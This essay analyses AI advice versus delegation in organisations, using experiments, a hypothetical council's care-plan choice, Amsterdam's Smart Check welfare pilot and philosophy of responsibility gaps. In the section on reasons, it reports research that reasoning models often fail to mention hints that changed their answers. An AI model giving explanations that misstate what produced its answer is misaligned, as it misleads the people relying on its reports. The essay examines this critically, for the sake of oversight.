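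*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI systems performed alone and together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average results divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a small correction for sample size. A *g* of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

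| People and AI together, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers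 suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the Kenyan results.

Newer AI systems have not changed the pattern much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results were used for the second comparison. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work, so the estimates are less reliable than one would expect from so many results.

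Both analyses also slightly understate how useful the combinations are, because they compare them with the better of the two alternatives, chosen after the results are known, while a manager has to choose beforehand.

People might hold AI back less if they could learn when it is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most of the experiments were not designed to help participants learn, for example by telling them how their decisions turned out. Where participants got this feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do somewhat better. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the results. Still, people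 who see the results of their decisions for months may use AI advice better than volunteers who never see any.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared advice with delegation directly. They had 243 people, in 81 groups of three, bargain over coloured chips. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them, and on their turn they could propose a swap, such as seven red chips for three green. Each group played three games with three kinds of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

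- The adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

The help was optional on every turn. The researchers measured each group's gain as a share of the largest gain possible with its chips.

In an earlier study, groups without AI scored 0.537 on this scale. Access to the delegate raised the score by an estimated 0.084, the coach by 0.026 and the adviser by 0.006. The paper's abstract calls the delegate's effect significant, but after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons, the probability of a result at least this large by chance was 10%. The estimate also looks too high, because it implies that groups with the delegate reached about 0.62, while simulated groups of only AI players reached 0.595. Despite the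 delegate's larger estimated effect, more players wanted the adviser in future games (44%) than the delegate (19%).

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's lead to a "human filter", in which players with the adviser or coach ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious. This explains the coach's results fairly well, since only about 30% of players changed their offer after its comments, but it explains the adviser's results less well. Players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time. Accepted trades that began with AI help were worth almost as much to the two traders with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). Players also used the adviser for 55% of their offers, compared with 49% for the delegate.

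The larger gap was in trades that players proposed without AI help, which were worth 2.68 in the adviser's games and 3.11 in the delegate's. The researchers suggest that the delegate's good offers improved trading for everyone, but they accept that more skilled players may have chosen to play by hand in those games. Waiting for the model also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider the adviser's and coach's suggestions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people lose much by filtering advice, and the 106 earlier experiments are stronger evidence.

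### Where success can be measured

In almost all of this evidence, the researchers knew what counted as success. A hotel review was either fake or genuine, and the experimenters decided what each chip was worth. An organisation with a measure like that can test whether an AI system is better than its staff before delegating anything to it. The council, for example, could test whether an AI system predicts hospital admissions better than its assessors do. If the system is clearly more accurate, letting assessors overrule it at will would probably make the predictions worse.

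The council can't run such a test on the choice between Plans A, B and C. Suppose an AI system selects Plan A and the director changes it to Plan B. Her change is a mistake if plans are judged by total benefit, but an improvement if they are judged by the product of the two districts' benefits. Nobody can say whether she improved the decision without first choosing between those criteria, which is what the decision was about. Feedback would not help her either, because it can correct only her view of the facts.

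The chip game had a milder version of this problem. People tend to propose even swaps, such as one chip for one, and the scoring counted the smaller total gain from these swaps as a failure. Zhu and colleagues point out that such offers may build trust, which is useful to coworkers who will bargain again next year but not in a short game between strangers.

A supporter of delegation could answer that the council should first settle its aim, perhaps by setting its inequality aversion at 1, and then delegate the rest. This would work if councillors could agree on the number and the AI system applied it faithfully. Foster and Rawski's results give some reason to doubt that the system would apply it faithfully, because describing a firm's aims to a model moved the model's priorities only part of the way towards those aims.

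The council could instead delegate only the measurable parts of the work, such as estimating journey times and admissions, and leave the director to weigh one district against the other. Only three of the 106 experiments tested this kind of arrangement, in which people and AI are assigned separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain over the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not, although the researchers present this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

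## The case against AI advice

Software is better placed to estimate journey times, and the director to weigh one district against the other. This division of work succeeds only if she does the weighing herself. Critics of AI advice doubt that she will, and they object to what clients lose when she doesn't.

### No mandate to weigh people's interests

Choosing between Plans A and C means deciding how much a rural client's care counts against a town client's. Councillors may decide this because residents elected them and can vote them out, and the director may decide it because councillors gave her the job. The argument from mandate runs as follows:

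1. Deciding how much some people's interests count against others' requires a mandate, meaning authority that comes from those people or from a body that answers to them.
2. An AI adviser's recommendation contains such a decision.
3. The vendor's training helps to determine that decision, and the vendor has no mandate from anyone in the two districts.
4. A council that simply follows the recommendation therefore lets somebody without a mandate weigh its clients' interests.

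The evidence that organisations inherit a vendor's values supports the third premise. Park calls this "stacked delegation" because the organisation delegates its judgement to a model whose limits another company controls.

AI systems have no mandate, but neither do consultants and economists, whose advice councils have taken for decades. An adviser doesn't need a mandate as long as someone who has one makes the choice. The director could ask councillors to vote on a value for inequality aversion and then publish it, so that a councillor who disliked the resulting plan could point to the number she would change.

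This reply works, but it requires more openness than most organisations practise. The director can ask a consultant why his report favours the town. She can ask a language model too, but its answer may not describe what produced its recommendation, and the next update may change its priorities. A council that never states how it weighs people's interests will tend to adopt the adviser's weights without noticing. The argument therefore counts against delegating any choice between people's interests until someone with a mandate has set the weights, but against taking advice only when the decision maker adopts weights she has never examined. It is weaker in a private company, where the owners give managers a mandate to set prices and wages, although the customers and employees never gave them one.

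### When advice becomes the decision

A person controls a decision only if she would reject bad advice. If people often fail to reject bad advice from an AI system, they are in effect delegating decisions to it, even though no one chose to delegate.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. All of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence is against it. People defer to bad recommendations and also override good ones. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. Oversight is also harder when time is short, and Green notes that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

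Language models may be harder to oversee than the software Green studied. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, and that their tone is the same on every subject. The director therefore can't tell from the tone when a model moves from travel times, which it can look up, to what rural clients want, which it may be guessing. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people followed AI advice despite clear evidence against it, which left them and others worse off.

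A person who agrees with an AI adviser may be deferring to it or may have already held the same view. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes measures that separate the two by recording the person's answer before she sees the advice. One of them, weight of advice, is the distance she moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first answer and the advice. An assessor who would have awarded 10 hours, sees a recommendation of 6 and settles on 7 has moved 3 of the 4 hours, so the weight is 0.75.

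In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected some of the AI's right advice and followed most of its wrong advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which is about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, participants were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI.

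So these people were far from passive, but they had little idea when to intervene. Changing how the interface presented the advice didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. From one version of the interface to another, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They had become more trusting of all the advice, which improved their results only because the advice was usually right.

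A defender of AI advice can answer that organisations have barely tried to present it well. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises studies in which prompting people to think before accepting an answer reduced overreliance, and others in which showing sources helped people reject wrong answers. But the prompts were less popular with users, so a vendor competing for users has a reason to leave them out. Green proposes that, before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should show that people can oversee the algorithm in the way planned, and submit that case to public review.

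The argument from deference is strongest against advice that is safe only if a person catches its mistakes, but it doesn't support leaving people in charge. Taken alone, the 75% and the 64% would imply that the participants should not have been involved, which is the case for delegation. No such score exists for a choice like the council's, so a director who can't tell good advice from bad has no other guide.

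### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Suppose the council adopts Plan A and a rural client asks why she now gets fewer hours. The council owes her the reasons that produced the decision, because without them she can't tell whether it rests on a mistake about her. If an AI model's stated reasons aren't what produced its answer, the council doesn't meet that obligation by passing them on.

Randomness alone is reason to doubt that the reasons given in a language model's answer fully explain its recommendation. The same model can recommend Plan A one time and Plan B the next, justifying Plan A by the extra hours of care and Plan B by equal treatment. Both justifications may be sensible, but neither will include the fact that the director got that answer partly by chance.

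Researchers test whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions using it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), when hints changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and choosing an exam answer is not much like choosing a care plan, but the result is a reason not to take a model's account of itself on trust. An inaccurate explanation can also do harm by being persuasive. *Is That Clear?* summarises some studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations.

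Human officials don't always give their real reasons either, and often don't know them. Perhaps the client can fairly demand only a justification that somebody endorses and that she can contest. People often accept good arguments from unreliable sources. If the director reads the model's argument for Plan A, checks the figures and finds it convincing, it becomes her reason, whatever went on inside the model.

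That answer fails if she signs in ten seconds, because she then has no reasons of her own and the client receives an explanation that may have had little to do with the result. The argument therefore counts heavily against delegating such decisions to a language model, and against sign-off that amounts to delegation, but hardly at all against advice that someone has thought through. It also depends on the kind of software. Some scoring models can show exactly how much each input added to a score, so the reasons they give are the ones that produced it, though those reasons may still be bad.

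### The same people losing everywhere

A rejected job applicant can usually try another employer. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, a situation called algorithmic monoculture, the next one may reject her for the same reason. Creel and Hellman objected to this on philosophical grounds in 2022, arguing that organisations that share a model also share its mistakes, and that it is worse for the same people to bear every mistake than for different people to bear one each.

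Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms with a common algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use an independent but less accurate method. For example, three people apply to two firms, which each hire one person in turn. Two applicants are equally good and the third, Carl, is weaker. A shared algorithm ranks Carl last 75% of the time, second 20% and first 5%. The firms hire its top two, so one of them hires Carl 25% of the time.

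If each firm instead uses its own, slightly worse method, which ranks Carl last 70% of the time, second 24% and first 6%, the first firm hires him 6% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm has to choose between Carl and one good applicant, and it wrongly chooses Carl 18% of the time (the 6% when it ranks him first, plus half of the 24% when it ranks him second). The chance that either firm hires him is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.18, or about 23%. The second firm does better because it makes its own ranking instead of inheriting the first firm's mistake.

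*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability, and scoring models from one vendor, pymetrics, recommended or rejected them for each position. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation of people who apply more widely, the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

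Most of the employers had separate models. One likely reason the rejections still coincided is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt an applicant's chances with several employers. Some of the people rejected everywhere may have suited none of the jobs they chose, but when the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each applicant got at least one recommendation.

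The study also found a racial disparity that does not appear in the overall averages. American regulators look closely at a hiring test if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions combined, no racial group fell below that threshold, but Black applicants fell below it in about 11% of positions, which received about 26% of their applications.

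Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give the strongest reply, and Raghavan is one of the two researchers behind the 2021 result. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves exactly as many people without work as separate algorithms do. In the example of three applicants and two firms, now with random rankings, a shared ranking can come out in six ways, and a given applicant gets no job in two of them. Two separate rankings can come out in 36 ways, and she gets no job in 12, so her chance of going without a job is one in three either way. They add that a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect. They concede more to the objection about lost information, although they think a shared system that combined several algorithms could overcome it, if one could be built in practice.

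Their arithmetic is right, but it covers only one kind of good. A disabled woman in the rural district may need care from the council, an adapted flat from a housing association and a grant from a charity. If all three organisations consult a model that underrates isolation, the number of refusals across the county stays the same, but all three refuse her. Spreading the refusals across more people would be fairer, because someone who already has the flat can more easily do without the grant.

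These studies concern scoring and ranking, whereas a language model's advice varies with how the question is worded, which should make organisations' decisions less alike. But buying from different vendors gives less protection than one might expect, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Monoculture counts against both advice and delegation, and counts more the more closely organisations follow the model's recommendations. It gives the council's director little reason to change her own behaviour, because the harm comes from what many organisations do together, and is more a problem for regulators and large buyers.

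### Losing the experience to judge advice

Judging a care plan takes knowledge that isn't in the file, such as which villages the snow cuts off and which clients say they are fine when they aren't. Managers gain that knowledge by working through decisions themselves. If an AI adviser works through the decisions for them, they stop gaining that knowledge, and the organisation becomes less able to check the advice the longer it relies on it.

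Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and his co-authors call this "epistemic deskilling". Dunham (2026) reports in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* that they think it most likely under time pressure, when a manager asks a chatbot for a solution instead of talking to the people involved. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would lower *E*, the probability that the superior knows enough to choose for herself. If the director's *E* fell from 20% to 10%, the adviser's choice would prevail in 81% of cases instead of 72%, though the director's formal authority would be unchanged.

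Lindebaum and his co-authors also describe the opposite path, in which managers who know they will have to answer for a decision think it through and may learn from the AI adviser as they do so. Pete Dusché, a leadership consultant whom Dunham interviewed, adds that time pressure and accountability are separate conditions that can occur together, as they do for most directors in a working week.

The argument is plausible but so far unproven. Dunham cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, in which those with more confidence in AI tools reported less critical engagement with the results. The survey covers how people treated AI output at one moment, so it can't show that anyone's judgement got worse over the years. An adviser that saved the director a day of paperwork might even give her time to visit the villages. The danger is greater when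 managers delegate decisions to AI, because they then get no practice at all, and it grows if the organisation ever has to take those decisions back from the AI.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do what critics ask for, and its experience is relevant to several of these arguments. Its system, Smart Check, was a scoring model that estimated how likely a welfare application was to need investigation. It was not a language model and wrote no advice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the detailed figures.

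When someone applied for benefits, a caseworker decided whether to pass the application to investigators. The investigators could demand bank records or turn up at the applicant's home, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. From 2019 the city worked on a model to take over the caseworkers' screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

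The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model that shows how each fact affects the score, so the explanation for each flag matched how the score was calculated. According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision, and staff were trained not to trust the model too much.

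The city also had to decide what counts as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

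The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. No adjustment could have equalised all four, because the measures conflict when one group has a higher share of applications worth investigating. The figures imply that this share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% for Dutch ones, although the labels came from earlier investigators, who may have been biased. Officials chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would carry the same burden of mistaken investigations.

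The city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those of people with non-Western nationalities and more to those of people with Western nationalities. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost vanished, but the gap between parents and other applicants widened.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, got the city to drop some of the scoring variables, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. Elected councillors learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, objected that the many protocols had obscured political questions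 the city council had never debated, such as when profiling is justified.

In the pilot in spring and summer 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers used to flag only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the bias. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, because the pilot covered so few applications.

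Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says instead that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have ruled out a direct comparison.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

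Leaving the final decision to a human couldn't have solved the city's problem, because much of the harm to a wrongly flagged applicant comes before anyone decides. An official could still approve an honest applicant, but couldn't undo the weeks of delay and suspicion. The bias tests weren't enough either, because the model behaved differently on new applicants. The Dutch researcher Hilde Weerts similarly says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. A small pilot that the city was willing to stop probably did more good than the tests before it.

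The case is weaker evidence for leaving such decisions to people. While building the model, the city also measured its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that Smart Check wrongly flagged in the pilot. Amsterdam had abandoned the model because of bias, but it returned to a process biased in the same direction. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

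## Who is responsible when AI advisers disagree

In Amsterdam, one named official could stop the pilot, and he did. It is harder to say who is responsible when several AI advisers disagree and a person chooses among their answers. Suppose the council's director reads three advisers' recommendations, each for a different plan, and adopts Plan A. A rural client who lives alone now gets one visit a day instead of two. One afternoon she falls and breaks her hip, and nobody finds her until the carer comes the next morning. Under Plan B, a carer would have visited that evening. The client's daughter asks the council who is responsible.

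### Explaining, blaming and putting things right

The daughter may want an explanation. Whoever owes her one is answerable for the decision, even if it was a good one. She may want to know who is blameworthy, meaning who deserves criticism or punishment. Or she may mainly want somebody to restore the evening visit and pay for extra care. The duty to repair harm in this way can fall on people who did nothing wrong. A driver who skids on ice she couldn't have foreseen isn't to blame for hitting her neighbour's wall, but she should still help to mend it.

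MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* borrows a similar division from the philosopher Hans Jonas, between the responsibility to compensate for damage and the responsibility that others enforce through punishment. It criticises companies' responsible AI practices for stopping at these two. Jonas cared more about the duty people have to look after those they have power over, which applies before any harm occurs.

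Blame traditionally has two conditions, which go back to Aristotle. A person meets the control condition if she could really have acted differently, and the knowledge condition if she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might result. People can't escape blame by staying ignorant of what they should have known, so a surgeon who removes the wrong kidney because he never read the notes has no excuse. Both conditions come in degrees. A director with a free week has more control over a decision than one with ten minutes, and deserves more blame for a bad one. Answerability requires less than blame, because the daughter can ask for the director's reasons even if nobody could have foreseen the fall.

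Anyone who asks an AI model to review such a case should word the question carefully. Hosseini and colleagues found that models with extended reasoning agreed closely with people about how far a patient was "responsible" for missing out on a kidney. But all kinds of models were much less willing than people to call the patient "at fault", and the change of word did not affect people's answers in the same way. A council that used a model to review the fall might therefore get a milder verdict if it asked about fault rather than responsibility.

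### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no one can fairly be blamed. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create such gaps. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does, because one of them can predict and control it. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change with use. Matthias concluded, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) summarises him, that unpredictable and opaque behaviour makes it increasingly difficult to hold designers or operators fully responsible.

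Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, its commanding officer doesn't control which targets it chooses, and nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft. Sparrow concluded that it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible, and that armies therefore should not use such weapons.

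AI advice differs from Sparrow's case because a person decides after the machine has produced its output. The director could have chosen Plan B by saying so, so she had control in the most basic sense. Any responsibility gap in the council's case must come from limits on what she could know, or from conditions that left her little real control.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people who worry about "the" responsibility gap are worrying about four different things:

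- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to others, or to themselves, what they did and why.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from the officials who exercise power over them.
- In an active responsibility gap, people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it.

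The last three can exist even when somebody is clearly to blame. A director who signed Plan A in ten seconds may deserve blame for that, but she has no reasons to give the daughter. This is an accountability gap, a harmful outcome that nobody can be made to explain, answer for or put right. It is probably the more common danger with AI advice.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no special responsibility gap. In his view, holding someone responsible is a flexible practice with several forms, including asking for reasons, criticising character and imposing sanctions. When one form doesn't suit a new kind of system, others can still be applied to the people around it, and some may even be directed at the system itself. His argument works better for advice than for autonomous weapons, since an adviser always has a human decision maker beside it. But it shows only that people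 can find somebody to hold responsible, not that this person deserves it, and a flexible practice can also produce a scapegoat.

The AI model is a poor candidate for blame. Bertina and Shakeri call language models "irresponsible counselors" because users feel that someone understands and advises them, although the model has no intentions and can't answer for its advice. Philosophers dispute whether some future system could be responsible, but the council's case doesn't depend on the answer. Retraining the model would not explain the decision to the daughter or pay for her mother's care.

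### Many hands and crumple zones

It was hard to tell who was responsible for an organisation's decisions long before organisations used AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. In the council's case, councillors set the budget, a procurement team bought access to the models, an analyst may have written the description of the plans, three vendors trained the models, and the director chose between the plans. Each can truthfully say that the client would not have been alone that night if others had acted differently.

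Thompson proposed asking what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for things they couldn't have known about, and blaming only the organisation, because that lets every individual in it carry on as before. AI advice makes individual responsibility harder to judge because some of the contributors are now outside the organisation. The staff at a vendor who influenced how its model weighs people's interests will never hear about the client.

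People can also make the opposite mistake and put all the blame on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, a skill that automation had given them little chance to practise.

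Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes an employee at an American retailer who used AI to automate customer emails. An error in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The story comes from a company that has an interest in telling it, because it sells software for monitoring employees. The employee made the error, but somebody also allowed an automated system to email thousands of customers without a check. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware puts the principle well: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake."

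The director could also be blamed for mistakes she had little chance to catch, mainly because she signed off on them. If the council expects her to review forty AI recommendations a week, she may not have time to check each one properly.

### Does disagreement leave nobody at fault?

The models' disagreement seems to make the gap wider. The argument goes as follows:

1. The director has no good grounds for trusting one model more than the others.
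2. Whichever plan she chooses, she can cite a credible adviser that recommended it, so her choice is reasonable and she is not at fault.
3. The vendors disclaim the decision, so they are not at fault.
4. Nobody else chose the plan, so nobody is at fault for what it did to the client.

She can directly examine the plans she has to choose between. She can check any disputed facts, and make the value judgement herself or ask councillors to make it. She can do this even though she may well be unable to tell which model deserves more trust, since none has a track record on choices like this one.

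Suppose she does all this and still finds the reasons evenly balanced. She chooses Plan A, explains why, and the client falls. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but this is no reason for alarm, because people often make careful decisions that end badly, with or without AI. The council still owes the daughter an explanation and help. A responsibility gap is troubling when somebody seems to deserve blame but the way the decision was made gives everyone an excuse.

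The director can cite a credible adviser for any choice, but that undermines her use of the advice as an excuse. Relying on an adviser excuses a mistake when it was a sensible way to avoid mistakes. If she may cite whichever model agrees with her, she could have excused Plan A, B or C equally well, and the advice gave her no reason to choose any of them. If only one plan is right, at least two of the three models are wrong, so picking a model at random gives her at most a one in three chance of being right, even if each model is right 90% of the time on other questions. If no plan is uniquely right because the disagreement is about values, the models' accuracy on other questions doesn't matter.

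A vendor cannot remove its moral responsibility for a defect by disclaiming it, any more than the maker of a ladder with a cracked rung can by telling buyers to take care. A contract can settle who pays whom. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 warns in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) that vendors may seek indemnification, a promise by the buyer to cover the vendor's losses, and advises buyers to negotiate. But the daughter has signed no contract with the vendor. The disclaimer does count against the director, because she can hardly defend her decision by citing an adviser whose maker told her not to rely on it.

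Concluding that nobody is at fault also overlooks the people who set up the decision process. If the council gave its director three AI models and no time to check them, whoever arranged that may be to blame even if they never saw Plan A. Several people can also each be slightly at fault for a serious harm, since shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%.

Disagreement usually gives the director less of an excuse. If she had seen only a recommendation for Plan A, she might believe that any competent adviser would say the same. Once she has seen the other two answers, she knows that the choice is open to dispute and that at least one model gave rural clients priority. If she carries on without finding out why, she can't plead ignorance. The disagreement therefore helps to satisfy the knowledge condition for blame and narrows the responsibility gap.

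However, a warning increases her responsibility only if she can act on it. If the three answers arrive five minutes before the budget meeting and she has no authority to postpone it, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set the timetable. The warning would also mean less if the models disagreed every day about almost everything, including the order of items on an agenda. She would then need to decide which disagreements to look into based on how much is at stake for clients.

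### Choosing the adviser, or asking only one

A director who already wants Plan C can keep asking until an AI model recommends it. If a model recommends Plan C with a probability of 10%, as one did in the earlier illustration, she has a 52% chance of getting that answer within seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷) and an 88% chance within twenty. She can improve her odds by rewording the question or trying other vendors. If she files only that recommendation, a later reader can learn nothing from it about the merits of Plan C, because she could have produced a similar document for any of the plans.

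People choose human agents in much the same way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could choose an agent to decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to choose the agents who would give least, and donations fell. Nobody had to be openly selfish, since the person with the money only picked an agent and the agent only did the job. The paper's own study had a more hopeful result. Delegation to artificial agents encouraged prosocial behaviour in a game where a group must contribute to avoid a shared loss, so delegating doesn't always make people less generous.

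Shopping for advice makes the director more blameworthy than choosing Plan C on her own authority would. She controlled the result, she knew about the contrary answers, and she misled anyone who read the file. Still, she may have good reasons to prefer one adviser. If a model has proved better at estimating journey times, she can rely on it for that, because the reason holds whichever plan the estimates favour. She can also ask a model for the best case for Plan C, as long as she records that she asked for it. A fair test is whether she would have used the same adviser, and kept its answer on file, if it had recommended another plan.

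A director who asks one model, gets Plan A and never learns that others would have disagreed may still be responsible, because the knowledge condition also covers what she should have known. Even if seeing a conflict makes a manager more responsible, never asking a second model doesn't necessarily protect her. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an earlier failure to find something out a "benighting act", and argues that the failure itself may be what deserves blame.

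How much the director should have found out depends on how much effort it takes to ask and what is at stake. A second query takes a minute, and the plan affects frail people for a year. By 2026 researchers had published many tests showing that models can disagree, and comparing models was common. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey by the research company GWI in which 36% of British business leaders said they check AI output with a different AI tool. GWI, which sells survey data, warns that this can add to the confusion and recommends using such data instead. Even so, a director who made such a large decision on one unchecked answer would find it hard to claim that she couldn't have known.

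In deciding how much to blame a director for a plan, the number of AI models she consulted matters less than whether she thought about the plan herself. A director who consulted one model, checked its figures and spoke to rural clients deserves less blame than one who consulted five and adopted the majority answer without reading it.

### Second opinions in medicine

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask what should happen when a doctor and an AI system disagree. They start with how second opinions work between doctors. A patient may ask for one, a doctor may want one, or the rules may require one, as they do for breast cancer screening in Germany. The two doctors are peers, so each opinion deserves equal weight and a disagreement should make both less confident. They exchange reasons, and the doctor in charge must then be able to justify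 her final diagnosis.

Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system can't take part in this exchange. It finds correlations in data, and a doctor who disagrees with it can't ask for its reasons or persuade it with hers. She must either accept a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel compare her to a doctor whose excellent colleague sends a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. That doctor shouldn't simply adopt her colleague's view, however good his record, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

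They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". If the AI system's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's initial one, she must get a second opinion from another doctor. If it matches hers, she can go ahead. The AI system then saves time in most cases, and doctors settle the rest and bear all the responsibility.

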